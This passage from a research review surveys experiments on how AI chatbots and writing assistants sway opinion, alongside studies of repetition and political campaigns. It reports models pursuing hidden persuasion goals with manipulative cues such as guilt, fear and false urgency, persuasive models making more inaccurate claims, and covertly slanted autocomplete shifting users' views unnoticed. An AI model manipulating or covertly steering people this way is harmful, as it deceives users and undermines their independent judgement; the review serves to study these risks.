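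Developers have released much stronger models since these experiments, so the figures may understate what AI can now do, though it is hard to estimate by how much. Among models the researchers trained in the same way, larger ones were more persuasive, but among commercial models there was no reliable relationship between size and persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok 3 (9.1), although both of those are probably much larger. Training details that outsiders can't see may matter more than size.

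### Many claims, less accuracy

The researchers also told the models to use different persuasive strategies. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence worked best. Telling it to appeal to the person's moral values, or to use deep canvassing, a technique from doorstep campaigns in which the persuader first listens at length, worked less well than simply telling it to be persuasive. Strategies that produced more checkable claims also tended to persuade more, by about 0.3 points per additional claim. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise.

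The number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion between conditions. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the claims themselves changed people's minds. The researchers randomised the instructions, not the number of claims, and an instruction to use facts could also change a model's tone or confidence. The estimated correlation across strategies was 0.76, but the interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99, so the true correlation could be negligible or almost perfect.

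An AI fact-checker with web access rated 81% of the models' 466,769 claims as more true than false, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. But the methods that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When GPT-4o (March 2025) was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Its overall share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower than that of its less persuasive predecessor. Selecting replies for persuasiveness lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points.

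The falsehoods may be a by-product rather than a cause of the persuasion. Across the experiments, inaccurate claims did not add to persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The researchers also told one Llama model to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive. That is a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

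To estimate what a persuader could achieve by combining the best methods, Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations with the highest predicted effect. These moved people by 15.9 points, and those who had initially disagreed by 26.5 points. The chatbots made 22 checkable claims per conversation, about 30% of them inaccurate. At 0.3 points per claim, the additional claims would explain about 5 of the 6.5 points by which these conversations exceeded the average.

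### Why studies of microtargeting disagree

Microtargeting means using data about individuals to decide which political message each one receives. It can only help if people respond differently to the same message, and Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, cite research suggesting that they mostly don't. In their own experiment with 8,587 Americans, tailored messages from GPT-4 did no better than generic ones. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found an advantage for personalised messages in most of their tests. So did Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, although only up to a point. The three teams tested quite different things:

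| Study | What people received | Data behind the tailoring | Comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tappin and colleagues | A ready-made video advertisement that an algorithm chose for them | One to four traits, such as party, age or moral values | The advertisement that worked best overall | Support for a policy |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | A new 200-word message from GPT-4 | One to nine of ten demographic and political facts | A generic message, or one tailored to the wrong facts | Support for a policy position |
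| Matz and colleagues | Advertisements and appeals from ChatGPT | Personality, motivation or moral values | Mostly messages fitted to a different kind of person | How persuasive the message seemed, and willingness to pay |

The choice of comparison can reverse the conclusion about microtargeting. On support for NATO, Hackenburg and Margetts found an effect of 5.6 points for messages tailored to the recipient, 1.0 for messages tailored to somebody else and 8.4 for a generic message. Tailoring therefore looks effective against wrongly tailored messages but not against the generic one. Averaged over four issues, the effects were 4.8 points for correct tailoring, 3.1 for incorrect tailoring and 6.2 for the generic message. Of the three gaps between these averages, only the one between the generic and the wrongly tailored messages was statistically significant.

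Most of the evidence from Matz and colleagues compares matched with mismatched messages, and they acknowledge that this can't separate the benefit of a good match from the harm of a bad one. In their last study, which also included generic advertisements and had 297 participants, people who first saw a personalised advertisement for a weekend in Rome were willing to pay $117 more for the trip than those who first saw a generic one. There was no significant difference for Nike shoes, and neither result concerns politics.

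In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) estimated that matching political advertisements to personality would persuade 2,490 more people in every 100,000. They counted people as persuaded if they rated the advertisement's persuasiveness above the midpoint of a five-point scale. But someone can find an appeal for climate action well written without changing their mind about climate policy, so the estimate doesn't show how many people would change their opinions, let alone their votes.

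Teeny and Matz objected that GPT-4 had hardly tailored its messages, and that Hackenburg and Margetts had used simple demographic facts instead of richer psychological ones. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) accepted the first point but replied to the second that party, age and race strongly shape political attitudes, and that campaigns have these facts but seldom have personality profiles. Both sides could be right. Matz and colleagues point to algorithms that infer personality from online behaviour, so better data may become easier to get, but the benefit of using it to change political attitudes is still unproven.

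The advantage Tappin and colleagues found is more convincing because they compared targeted advertisements with a strong generic one. Their algorithm also had evidence about which people respond to which messages, which GPT-4 lacked. *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* (MIT News) reports that the team first tested advertisements on more than 23,000 people, then used the results to choose advertisements for more than 5,000 others. Targeting by a single trait beat the best generic advertisement by 70%, but further traits added nothing. The benefit also varied considerably between the two policies tested, a US immigration bill and a universal basic income.

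A gain of 70% can be consistent with the 0.43 points found in conversations. If a generic advertisement moves people by 1 point, a 70% gain adds only 0.7 points. Choosing the right advertisement can matter a great deal when people see just one. In a long conversation, a model can try several arguments, so a profile of the person adds less.

Telling people about the tailoring doesn't seem to protect them much. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) tested pop-up warnings on political advertisements in three studies and found that targeted advertisements kept an advantage. Matz and colleagues likewise found no detectable change when they told participants that an AI had written the advertisements for different personalities. Distrust of the source may reduce persuasion more. *Perceived political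 bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) reports that ChatGPT was less able to correct economic misconceptions when people perceived it as politically biased.

### Conversations about candidates

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI could also change preferences between candidates, whom most people already know a good deal about. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*, a conversation of about six minutes moved support in the 2024 US presidential race by nearly 4 points out of 100. Some Trump supporters came to view Harris more favourably. About a third of the shift remained weeks later. Experiments during elections in Canada and Poland also found persuasive effects.

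The US effect is less than half the average in the UK experiments. One likely reason is that months of campaigning had left voters with firmer views of Trump and Harris than most people have of an assigned policy question. The US conversations were also shorter. If prior knowledge is the main reason, AI should have its largest effects on unfamiliar questions. Most voters and many ministers would be unfamiliar with the question of whether to suspend an AI system after an accident.

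The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). That could have made them more resistant than someone who consults an assistant for neutral advice, or more willing to play along. In an accompanying commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai point out that models can spread "uneven inaccuracies" across the political spectrum even when explicitly instructed to be truthful.

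### Manipulation in policy, finance and health

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether appeals to fear or guilt make an AI more effective at persuasion. Such appeals may give people less to check than factual claims do. The paper defines manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason. The team at Google DeepMind ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants talked with Gemini 3 Pro, a model from late 2025, about public policy, investments or food supplements.

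In one condition, the model had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and was told to pursue it with manipulative cues. The eight cues included guilt, fear, false promises and false urgency. In another, it had a hidden goal but no instruction to use these cues, and it was told not to deceive people or invent information. A third group turned over information cards instead of talking to the model. The cards also favoured one side, so the study measures the effect of an AI conversation relative to reading one-sided material. Its effects therefore aren't directly comparable with those of Hackenburg and colleagues, whose control group received no persuasion.

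Akbulut and colleagues used another language model to look for the cues in the policy conversations. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the tested model had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. Yet both versions did about equally well on policy, and each beat the cards at strengthening beliefs, reversing them and getting people to agree to sign a petition. Donations did not differ significantly.

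Results in the other two domains were more mixed. In finance, instructions to manipulate helped the model strengthen existing beliefs, but not reverse them or get people to invest part of their bonus. In health, the manipulative version reversed more beliefs than the cards or the version with only a hidden goal. The hidden-goal version was worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs. Participants found the model repetitive on health, and the health cards, presented as reviews from a focus group, were unusually persuasive.

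More manipulation often made no detectable difference, but this doesn't show that it never helps. Only one of the two versions was instructed not to deceive, so they differed in more than their manipulative cues. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, while maligning other groups and casting doubt on the person's surroundings were associated with more. But a model may appeal to guilt because someone is already resisting, in which case the resistance would explain both the appeal and the smaller change in belief.

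The 8.8% figure shows that a model can use manipulative cues without instructions to do so. It does not estimate how often ordinary assistants manipulate people, because the model had a hidden goal in every conversation. A test of diffuse influence would need a condition in which the model had no assigned goal.

Results for participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while most comparisons between the UK and the US showed no significant difference. Much of the other evidence on AI persuasion comes from those two countries, so estimates of its effect on world opinion are largely guesswork.

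### From paid participants to a population

Researchers can pay people to discuss politics with a chatbot, but a campaign has to find people who will do it voluntarily. Hackenburg and colleagues consider this perhaps the most important limit on their findings. If a conversation moves people by 10 points but only one person in a hundred would agree to it, the average shift across the population is 0.1 point, the same as the slanted assistant produced in the opening comparison. For this reason alone, effects in real campaigns may be far smaller than in survey experiments.

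Attention is much less of an obstacle when people already want the conversation. A campaign would have to win the attention that a minister already gives a chatbot when asking for a second opinion, and that millions of people give an assistant when asking about their health or money. These experiments may therefore be better evidence of how much a trusted assistant could persuade its regular users than of how much a campaign's chatbot could persuade strangers.

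These experiments also test only a single sitting, so they don't show whether a tenth conversation would change people's views as much as the first, or whether people would become bored or suspicious.

Participants heard only one side, so the experiments measure how much that side gains when nobody argues for the other. These conditions are quite similar to a private consultation with an assistant, but unlike a presidential election, where both sides campaign.

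Averages can also hide people whose beliefs move in the wrong direction. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, discuss transcripts from an earlier experiment in which a chatbot called DebunkBot argued against conspiracy theories. Belief in the theories fell on average, but some participants dismissed the chatbot as naive, or as "a pile of wires and electrical impulses". Wardle and colleagues worry that such encounters could reinforce the original belief and make people distrust other chatbots later. They recommend following participants for longer and reading the transcripts, since the same instructions produce a different conversation with each person.

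The minister is the hardest case to judge from this evidence, because the participants were mostly online volunteers answering questions they had no power to decide. An experienced official has advisers, a reputation to protect and perhaps a settled view, all of which should reduce the effect of persuasion.

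## Laboratory experiments on repetition and biased writing assistance

In most of the experiments on persuasive conversation, the chatbot argued directly for a position. A slanted assistant can influence people less openly, by repeating a claim across many answers or by suggesting the next phrase while someone writes. Psychologists have studied repetition in the laboratory since the 1970s. Research on writing assistants that favour one side is much newer and comes closest to testing unnoticed influence by AI.

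### Repeated statements seem truer

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, participants read a list of obscure facts and falsehoods, then judge the truth of a second list that mixes some of these with new statements. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants and found that repetition raises truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations, after lowering the estimate to allow for signs that small studies with weak results were missing from the literature. An earlier meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues (2010) estimated the effect at 0.39 when comparing a statement's ratings before and after repetition, and 0.53 when comparing repeated statements with new ones.

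The usual explanation is that repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. This habit is reasonable where most of what people hear is true, but it also lets a source make a claim more believable by repeating it, without giving any argument for it.

The effect grows with repetition, but the gains shrink quickly. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people little-known facts up to 27 times in one session and asked them a week later how true each one seemed. The results from the 57 participants in their second experiment were:

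| Times seen a week earlier | Average truth rating (1 to 6) | Gain over a new statement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.64 | – |
| 1 | 4.26 | 0.62 |
| 9 | 4.78 | 1.14 |
| 18 | 4.72 | 1.08 |
| 27 | 4.87 | 1.23 |

A single exposure produced half the gain of 27 exposures. Hassan and Barber describe the curve as logarithmic because the logarithm of the number of exposures predicted the ratings better than the number itself. But the curve seems to flatten even faster than the logarithm they used, which would make the gain from 27 exposures almost five times the gain from one, rather than the observed two times.

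Fazio, Pillai and Patel, in *The effects of repetition on belief in naturalistic settings*, ran the experiment outside the laboratory by texting trivia to 435 Americans over 15 days. Belief kept rising up to 16 exposures. Each doubling of exposures added about the same amount, at most a quarter of a point on a six-point scale. It made no detectable difference whether the exposures came on consecutive days just before the final survey or at intervals over the two weeks.

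Because each repetition adds less than the last, showing a claim to many people has more total effect than showing it to the same people many times. On Hassan and Barber's figures, showing a claim 27 times to one person adds 1.23 points, while showing it once to each of 27 people adds nearly 17 points in total. A widely used assistant can easily reach many people, but so can a television advertisement. The diminishing gains also count against the idea that years of exposure to one claim will build up a very large effect in each person.

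Most of the effect also fades. In *The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021), 567 people in the UK sorted 64 statements by topic. They then rated a different quarter of the statements, mixed with new ones, on each of four occasions. On a seven-point scale, repeated statements scored higher than new ones by 0.68 points immediately, 0.39 after a day, 0.27 after a week and 0.14 after a month. About a fifth of the effect survived the month, compared with roughly two-fifths for the persuasive conversations. Ye and colleagues found no consistent decline with time, but they were mostly comparing different studies that used different tasks, so the direct test by Henderson and colleagues is better evidence.

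The effect lost 43% of its size in the first day. At that rate, only 2% would have remained after a week, but 40% remained. A model with one constant rate of forgetting fits this badly, and a small part of the effect seems to last much longer than the rest. Regular exposure could make that part accumulate, but Henderson and colleagues showed each statement only once before the test, so they could not see whether it does.

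### Opinions, implausible claims and wear-out

Repetition can easily raise belief in obscure trivia, because few people have reason to doubt it. It can also raise belief in much less plausible claims, but not enough to make people accept them. In *Is Earth a perfect square?*, Lacassagne, Bena and Corneille (2022) showed participants absurd statements five times. Participants then rated these statements as truer than new ones on average, but the average ratings stayed below the midpoint of the scale, and about half of the participants showed no effect or a reversed one. In *Repetition increases perceived truth equally for plausible and implausible statements*, Fazio, Rand and Pennycook (2019) concluded from a simulation and an experiment that repetition increases belief in all statements. Even if that is right, the increase matters little in practice when a person remains certain that the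 claim is false.

Prior opinions offer limited protection against the effect of repetition. In *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* (2024), people who accepted climate science rated sceptical claims as truer if they had seen them once before. In the first experiment, this increase did not differ significantly from the increase for claims that matched their views.

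Results for political opinions depend on what people do when they first read them. Riesthuis and Woods (2023), in *That's just like, your opinion, man*, used statements such as one calling the death penalty among the best deterrents to violent crime. When participants first classified each statement as fact or opinion, repetition had no detectable effect on the political opinions, whose average truth ratings were 4.18 out of 7 if repeated and 4.14 if new. When another group sorted the same statements by topic, the averages were 4.83 and 4.71. That difference is statistically significant but only 2% of the length of the scale. The study repeated the same statements for every participant, so the choice of statements could explain part of this small gap. It also measured how true participants thought the opinions were, not whether they agreed with them.

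Ye and colleagues give a much larger figure, 0.47 standard deviations, for a category of claims that includes opinions. That figure comes from only 12 of their 366 estimates, so the weaker result for political opinions is a better guide to how repetition works on contested issues. News headlines also showed a smaller effect (0.17, from 43 estimates) than trivia (0.41).

Another limitation is that in all but five of the 366 estimates, the same people judged both repeated and new statements, so the experiments measure how people judge familiar claims relative to unfamiliar ones. People who have heard one side for years have no such contrast. The five estimates that compared separate groups averaged 0.17, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.61, which is too wide to show whether repetition works when each person sees only one kind of statement.

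Repetition can also change what people like. In the mere-exposure effect, people come to like an unfamiliar, neutral thing, such as an abstract shape, more as they see it more often. A meta-analysis that Hassan and Barber cite found that liking rises up to about 62 exposures and then falls. Someone who saw a phrase once a day would reach that peak in about two months. The effect does not always appear, however. In experiments reported in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, people saw unfamiliar faces different numbers of times and then rated how much they thought they would like each person. The researchers found "substantial evidence against" any effect of repetition on liking.

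Repetition stops helping sooner with advertisements. In another meta-analysis that Hassan and Barber cite, attitudes improved for about 10 exposures and then got worse. One reason may be that people notice the attempt to persuade them. In an experiment by Koch and Zerback, participants read a newspaper interview in which the speaker said up to seven times that microcredit had reduced poverty. Repetition made the statement more believable, but it also made readers trust the speaker less and suspect persuasion, which worked against belief.

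A slanted assistant could avoid some of this wear-out because it need not repeat the same words. Ye and colleagues found that repeating only the gist of a statement worked at least as well as repeating it exactly, although few studies have tested this. Differently worded answers with the same slant would be harder to recognise as a campaign than repeated showings of one advertisement.

### Slanted autocomplete

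For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote unaided. The others had an assistant, based on the language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. A hidden instruction steered its suggestions either for or against social media.

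The assistant changed both the posts and the opinions that participants gave afterwards. Of those whose assistant favoured social media, 45% later said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote unaided. Opinions in this group shifted by 0.22 standard deviations, and opinions in the group with the critical assistant shifted by 0.19 in the other direction. Laziness explains only part of the change in the posts. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words, and even those who took four to six minutes to write five sentences produced posts that leaned toward the assistant's side. Posts by those who finished in under 160 seconds leaned about twice as far, which suggests that hurried writers are more easily influenced.

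Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who probably agreed with the assistant found its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who probably disagreed.

Several of the same researchers then ran two more experiments, on more contested issues, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026). A total of 2,582 people wrote short essays, and those who used a slanted assistant again moved toward its position. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both designs. The first experiment had 1,485 participants and used GPT-3.5 to suggest phrases in favour of standardised tests in education. The second had 1,097 and used GPT-4, with a liberal or conservative slant, on the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions,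 genetically modified organisms or fracking. In the second experiment, the researchers also measured opinions weeks before the writing task so they could track changes in individuals, and they found no change in the control group.

In the first experiment, people who wrote with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than people who wrote unaided. About 30% of users accepted none of the suggested words, and their views shifted too. These users chose to reject the suggestions, so they may differ from the rest. But Jakesch and colleagues had found that people accept fewer suggestions when they disagree with them. If that was also true here, the users who rejected everything probably started further from the assistant's position, and comparing them with the control group would understate how far they moved.

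A third group in the first experiment read the AI's arguments as a fixed list before writing. This had less effect than autocomplete, so new information can't be the whole explanation. Writing alongside the suggestions must add something, perhaps because people build the arguments into their own text. A slanted news summary or search answer is more like the fixed list than autocomplete, since the user only reads it. Such answers might have less effect per use than a writing assistant, though many people read AI answers far more often than they write essays.

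Dolan gives three mechanisms that the researchers consider possible but did not test. People may adjust their stated opinion to match what they have written, infer their opinion from what they have written, or have the assistant's arguments fresh in their minds. The shift among people who accepted no suggestions fits best with the last of these, although someone can also reject a suggested sentence and make its point in their own words. The mechanism affects how long the shift lasts. In Zaller's model, other arguments soon replace those that are merely fresh in the mind. A person who has published an essay and come to see its view as their own may hold that view for longer.

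### Why warnings failed

These experiments suggest that warning users about a slant would do little on its own. Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards, but neither warning reduced the shift. Most users saw no problem to guard against, as about three-quarters thought the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

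General warnings also do not reliably reduce illusory truth. More specific measures work better. When participants judge whether a statement is true on first reading it, the later effect of repetition is 0.10 standard deviations, compared with 0.42 when they do an unrelated task. In the studies that marked particular statements as false, for example through feedback or an unreliable source, repeated statements seemed slightly less true than new ones.

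These measures are hard to apply to a slanted assistant. Much of its output may be true or arguable points chosen from one side, so there is often no falsehood to mark. Naaman writes down his own thoughts before asking an AI for help, which seems a sensible precaution, but the experiments did not test it.

The same mechanism can have effects that many people would welcome. A study of 672 participants, described by the University of Chicago, found that writing with AI can reduce gender bias in evaluations of job candidates.

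### Comparison with persuasive conversations

A shift of nearly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5 equals about 12 points out of 100, and the UK conversations moved people by 9.4 points on average. The comparison is rough because the writing experiments used five answer options instead of a slider, covered a handful of issues instead of hundreds, and mostly took place in a different country. The earlier result of about 0.2 standard deviations would be only 5 points if the standard deviation were 25. Still, an influence that most people don't notice can evidently be about as strong in one sitting as an open attempt to persuade them.

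These results do not show that ordinary assistants have effects of that size. The slant in these experiments was hidden but strong. Jakesch and colleagues deliberately made it so to see what was possible, and independent raters judged that 86% of the full sentences the assistant suggested supported its assigned side. People also wrote about the issue on which the assistant was biased, whereas most everyday autocomplete completes routine text, such as emails about meetings. If the effect shrinks in proportion to the slant, an assistant with a tenth of the bias would move people by about 1 point, and an experiment would need roughly 20,000 participants to detect it. That proportionality is a guess, because these experiments did not vary the strength of the slant.

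Naaman told Science News that to flip an election, "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". That many people could flip a very close race if the shift lasted until election day and changed their votes, but the experiments measured neither.

### From one sitting to many

Both sets of writing experiments involved a single writing task, so they did not directly measure whether effects accumulate. Suppose someone writes with a slanted assistant once a week, each session moves their attitude by 12 points, and 40% of an effect survives a month. In the linear model, their attitude just after each session would eventually be 62 points from where it was before the first one. It is hard to believe that autocomplete could turn a committed opponent of the death penalty into a firm supporter. Either the effect fades much faster than that of a conversation, or later sessions add far less than the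 first.

The repetition experiments make it likely that each additional session of slanted writing assistance would add less than the one before. If the effect grew with repetition as it did for trivia, 27 sessions would have only about twice the effect of one. But the trivia experiments repeated the same sentence, while an assistant can supply new arguments in each session, which could keep the gains from shrinking so quickly.

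*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024) provides some evidence on repeated exposure to a biased AI, though on a task unrelated to politics. Participants judged 300 times whether the 12 faces in an image looked more sad or more happy overall. Each time, they then saw a biased AI's answer and could change their own. When the AI disagreed with them, they changed their answer 33% of the time. Interacting with it also made their own judgements more biased. But few people have firm prior views about an array of faces, and nobody argues with them about it afterwards, so their judgements in this task may be much easier to shift than their political attitudes.

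A direct test of accumulation would give people either a neutral or a slightly slanted assistant for several weeks, vary how often they use it, and measure their attitudes during those weeks and at least twice afterwards. The text-message study shows that this is practical, since 436 of the 576 people who signed up for five messages a day completed the final survey. If attitudes moved toward the slant for a week or two and then levelled off, the slant would only be replacing what people forget. If they kept moving, or stayed shifted months after people stopped using the assistant, that would be strong evidence for accumulation.

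## Field experiments with campaigns, news diets and social media feeds

In the experiments on conversations, repetition and writing assistants, people focused on the material because researchers had asked them to, and most answered questions about it soon afterwards. Field experiments also assign people to groups at random, but people encounter the material in everyday life, where they can ignore it, forget it or hear the opposite view. Election campaigns have much smaller effects in field experiments than AI conversations have in surveys. Some experiments that changed people's news or social media feeds for several weeks found larger effects, mainly on what people believed about current events and which issues they thought important.

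### Campaign contact in real elections

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 field experiments on US campaigns with nine of their own. The experiments tested mail, phone calls, doorstep visits and advertising, and in every one a real campaign chose whom to contact and what to say. The 40 existing experiments had these average effects on support for the campaign's side:

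| Election and timing | Effect in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary election | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measure | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

According to the first row, late contact wins over about one voter in 800, or one in 175 on the most optimistic reading. Unpublished studies are unlikely to change this, since the researchers learned of at least five that found no effect.

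For their own studies, Kalla and Broockman worked with Working America, an organisation that sends canvassers to people's homes. Voters first joined an online survey on many subjects. Canvassers then visited them with either a persuasive script or a placebo script, and the researchers compared only those who had come to the door. When they added these studies to the earlier ones, personal contact in the last two months had an average effect of 0.58 points, with an interval from −0.50 to 1.66. Poor canvassing doesn't explain the result, because the same organisation raised support for its candidate by about 11 points, measured a week later, when it canvassed six weeks before Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary.

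Kalla and Broockman think that voters in a general election have little left to learn from a campaign, because the party label tells most of them which candidate suits them and weeks of news coverage have supplied any other information they care to remember. A near-zero difference between the treatment and control groups suggests that individual voters have stopped responding. The common alternative explanation, that rival campaigns cancel each other out, would not produce that result in the linear decay model. An opposing campaign doesn't know who is in the control group, so its messages reach both groups equally and leave the difference between them intact.

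Contact seems to work better before a campaign is fully under way. Television advertisements for Rick Perry, a candidate for governor, raised support by 5.4 points at first, but the effect disappeared within a week. Working America's canvassing raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio by 5.9 points in late summer 2016. Near election day, the estimated effect on the same voters was −0.2 points, but with a standard error of 3 points, this estimate alone doesn't rule out that much of the effect had survived. The evidence that the method stopped working is better. When canvassers made the same case in the last weeks of the campaign, the immediate effect was −0.8 points, significantly different from the late-summer result.

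Persuasion on ballot measures, where voters decide a policy question directly and see no party label, is better supported. However, 12 of the 23 estimates come from a single study of mailings, so the evidence is narrower than it looks. Kalla and Broockman also describe the effects in primaries as clear, but the interval includes zero. A vote on whether to suspend an AI system would probably resemble a ballot measure more than a presidential race, since most voters would know little about the question and the parties might have no settled position. The 3-point average for ballot measures is therefore a better guide than the zero for candidates.

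Knowing something about voters helped campaigns persuade them in a few unusual cases. Before the 2008 Senate election in Oregon, a pro-choice group surveyed voters and wrote only to those who shared its view of abortion. Many of these voters did not know that the Republican senator was not consistently pro-choice. The letters corrected this and increased support for the group's side by 3.9 points, with an interval from 1.2 to 6.6. In North Carolina in 2016, a flyer attacking the Republican governor seemed to win over black voters and put off white ones. The canvassing organisation discovered this only by running an experiment. Kalla and Broockman expect such opportunities to be rare, partly because most voters don't answer surveys. An AI assistant that people consult every day could learn the same things without a survey, so this obstacle may matter less for AI than for campaigns.

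Campaigns can more easily change whether people vote than whom they vote for. In North Carolina, Working America's canvassers raised turnout by nearly 2 percentage points, and Kalla and Broockman estimate that the canvassers would have gained fewer votes by trying to change whom people supported.

### Advertisements, singly and by the hundred

Real campaigns differ from surveys in several ways, so experiments that change only some of them are useful. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, kept the survey setting but used real campaign material. Over 29 weeks of the 2016 presidential campaign, they showed 34,000 Americans either political advertisements or one for car insurance, then immediately asked about the candidates. They tested 49 advertisements in 59 experiments.

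On average, an advertisement moved a candidate's rating by 0.049 points on a scale from 1 to 5, equivalent to 1.2 points out of 100 (interval about 0.2 to 2.2). It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points (interval about −0.7 to 2.1). Between 92% and 95% of the people who saw political advertisements remembered seeing one, so inattention can't explain the small effects.

Persuasion therefore had little effect in this case, even with full attention and immediate measurement. The AI conversations about Trump and Harris moved support by nearly 4 points, while conversations about assigned policy questions moved opinions by more than 9. Much of the gap between AI experiments and campaign experiments must come from the subject and the format, and only part from distraction and forgetting. The comparison is rough because the experiments took place in different years and countries.

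Coppock and colleagues also looked for advertisements or audiences with much larger effects. Attack advertisements worked about as well as positive ones, and Democrats, Republicans and independents responded similarly. The differences between experiments were no larger than chance could produce, although each experiment was too small to detect a modest difference. If only the statistically significant results on candidate ratings had been published, readers would have seen one large positive effect and three negative ones, and might have invented theories to explain them. Because audiences responded similarly, there is a limit to what a campaign can gain by choosing who sees each advertisement.

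Most field experiments test only a single contact, which is a weakness. A prominent pollster compared this to giving one group a single potato chip and another none, then looking for a difference in their health. Kalla and Broockman accept that many effects, each too small to detect, could add up over a campaign.

*A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) tested a much larger dose. Acronym, a left-leaning non-profit organisation, spent $8.9 million over eight months on social media advertising against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden in five closely contested states. It selected voters without strong leanings who, according to its models, paid less attention to politics or were less likely to have a degree. The study compared 1,711,547 people in the treatment group with a randomly assigned control group of 287,735. People in the treatment group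 saw an average of 754 advertisements each, or about three a day.

Official records showed no overall effect on turnout (−0.06 percentage points, with an interval from −0.30 to 0.17). Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people the models predicted would lean toward Biden and fell by 0.3 among those predicted to lean toward Trump. This 0.7-point difference is barely statistically significant, with an interval from about zero to 1.4. The difference was larger in early voting, at 1.0 point, but the researchers had not planned that analysis.

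Turnout records don't include votes, so these results do not show whether 754 advertisements changed anyone's choice of candidate. Trump leaners may have stayed at home because the advertisements lowered their opinion of Trump, or because they became less enthusiastic without changing their opinion. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) came closer to measuring votes. They assigned digital advertisements to whole voting precincts and compared the Democratic share of the vote. The advertisements appeared more than 1.1 million times, and the effect was small and fairly precisely estimated.

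The Acronym experiment still provides some evidence about how effects accumulate. If 40% of an effect survives a month, the total effect of a constant daily push levels off at about 33 times the effect of a single day's push. An increase of 0.4 points in turnout would then correspond to a push of 0.012 points a day, about an eighth of the 0.1 points assumed in the worked example of a slanted assistant. Turnout and attitudes are different outcomes, so this comparison is only a reason not to assume that hundreds of exposures must have a large effect. People in these states were also seeing many other political messages, which may have reduced the effect of Acronym's, whereas users of a slanted assistant might hear much less about the question elsewhere.

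*Errata for A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* gives the cost of the advertising as $4.46 per voter. At that rate, each additional vote from a Biden leaner cost about $1,100. An organisation that has to buy attention therefore pays a lot for a small effect.

### Paying Fox News viewers to watch CNN

Campaign messages add a little to everything else a person sees, whereas *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* (Broockman and Kalla, 2025) tested a large change in people's news diet. In September 2020, the researchers paid regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative US television network, to watch its rival CNN. The 763 participants were overwhelmingly strong conservatives who watched an average of 14 hours of Fox a week, according to *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* (Lempinen, 2022). The researchers offered a random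 40% of them $15 an hour to switch during some evening programmes, and this group watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week for nearly four weeks.

The researchers paid participants only for the hours of viewing they could answer questions about. Picot reports in *Priority Theme Spotlight* that participants got 12.4 of 15 questions right on average, so they were evidently attentive. Broockman and Kalla had thought that such committed viewers, after years of hearing Trump attack CNN, might reject whatever the network told them.

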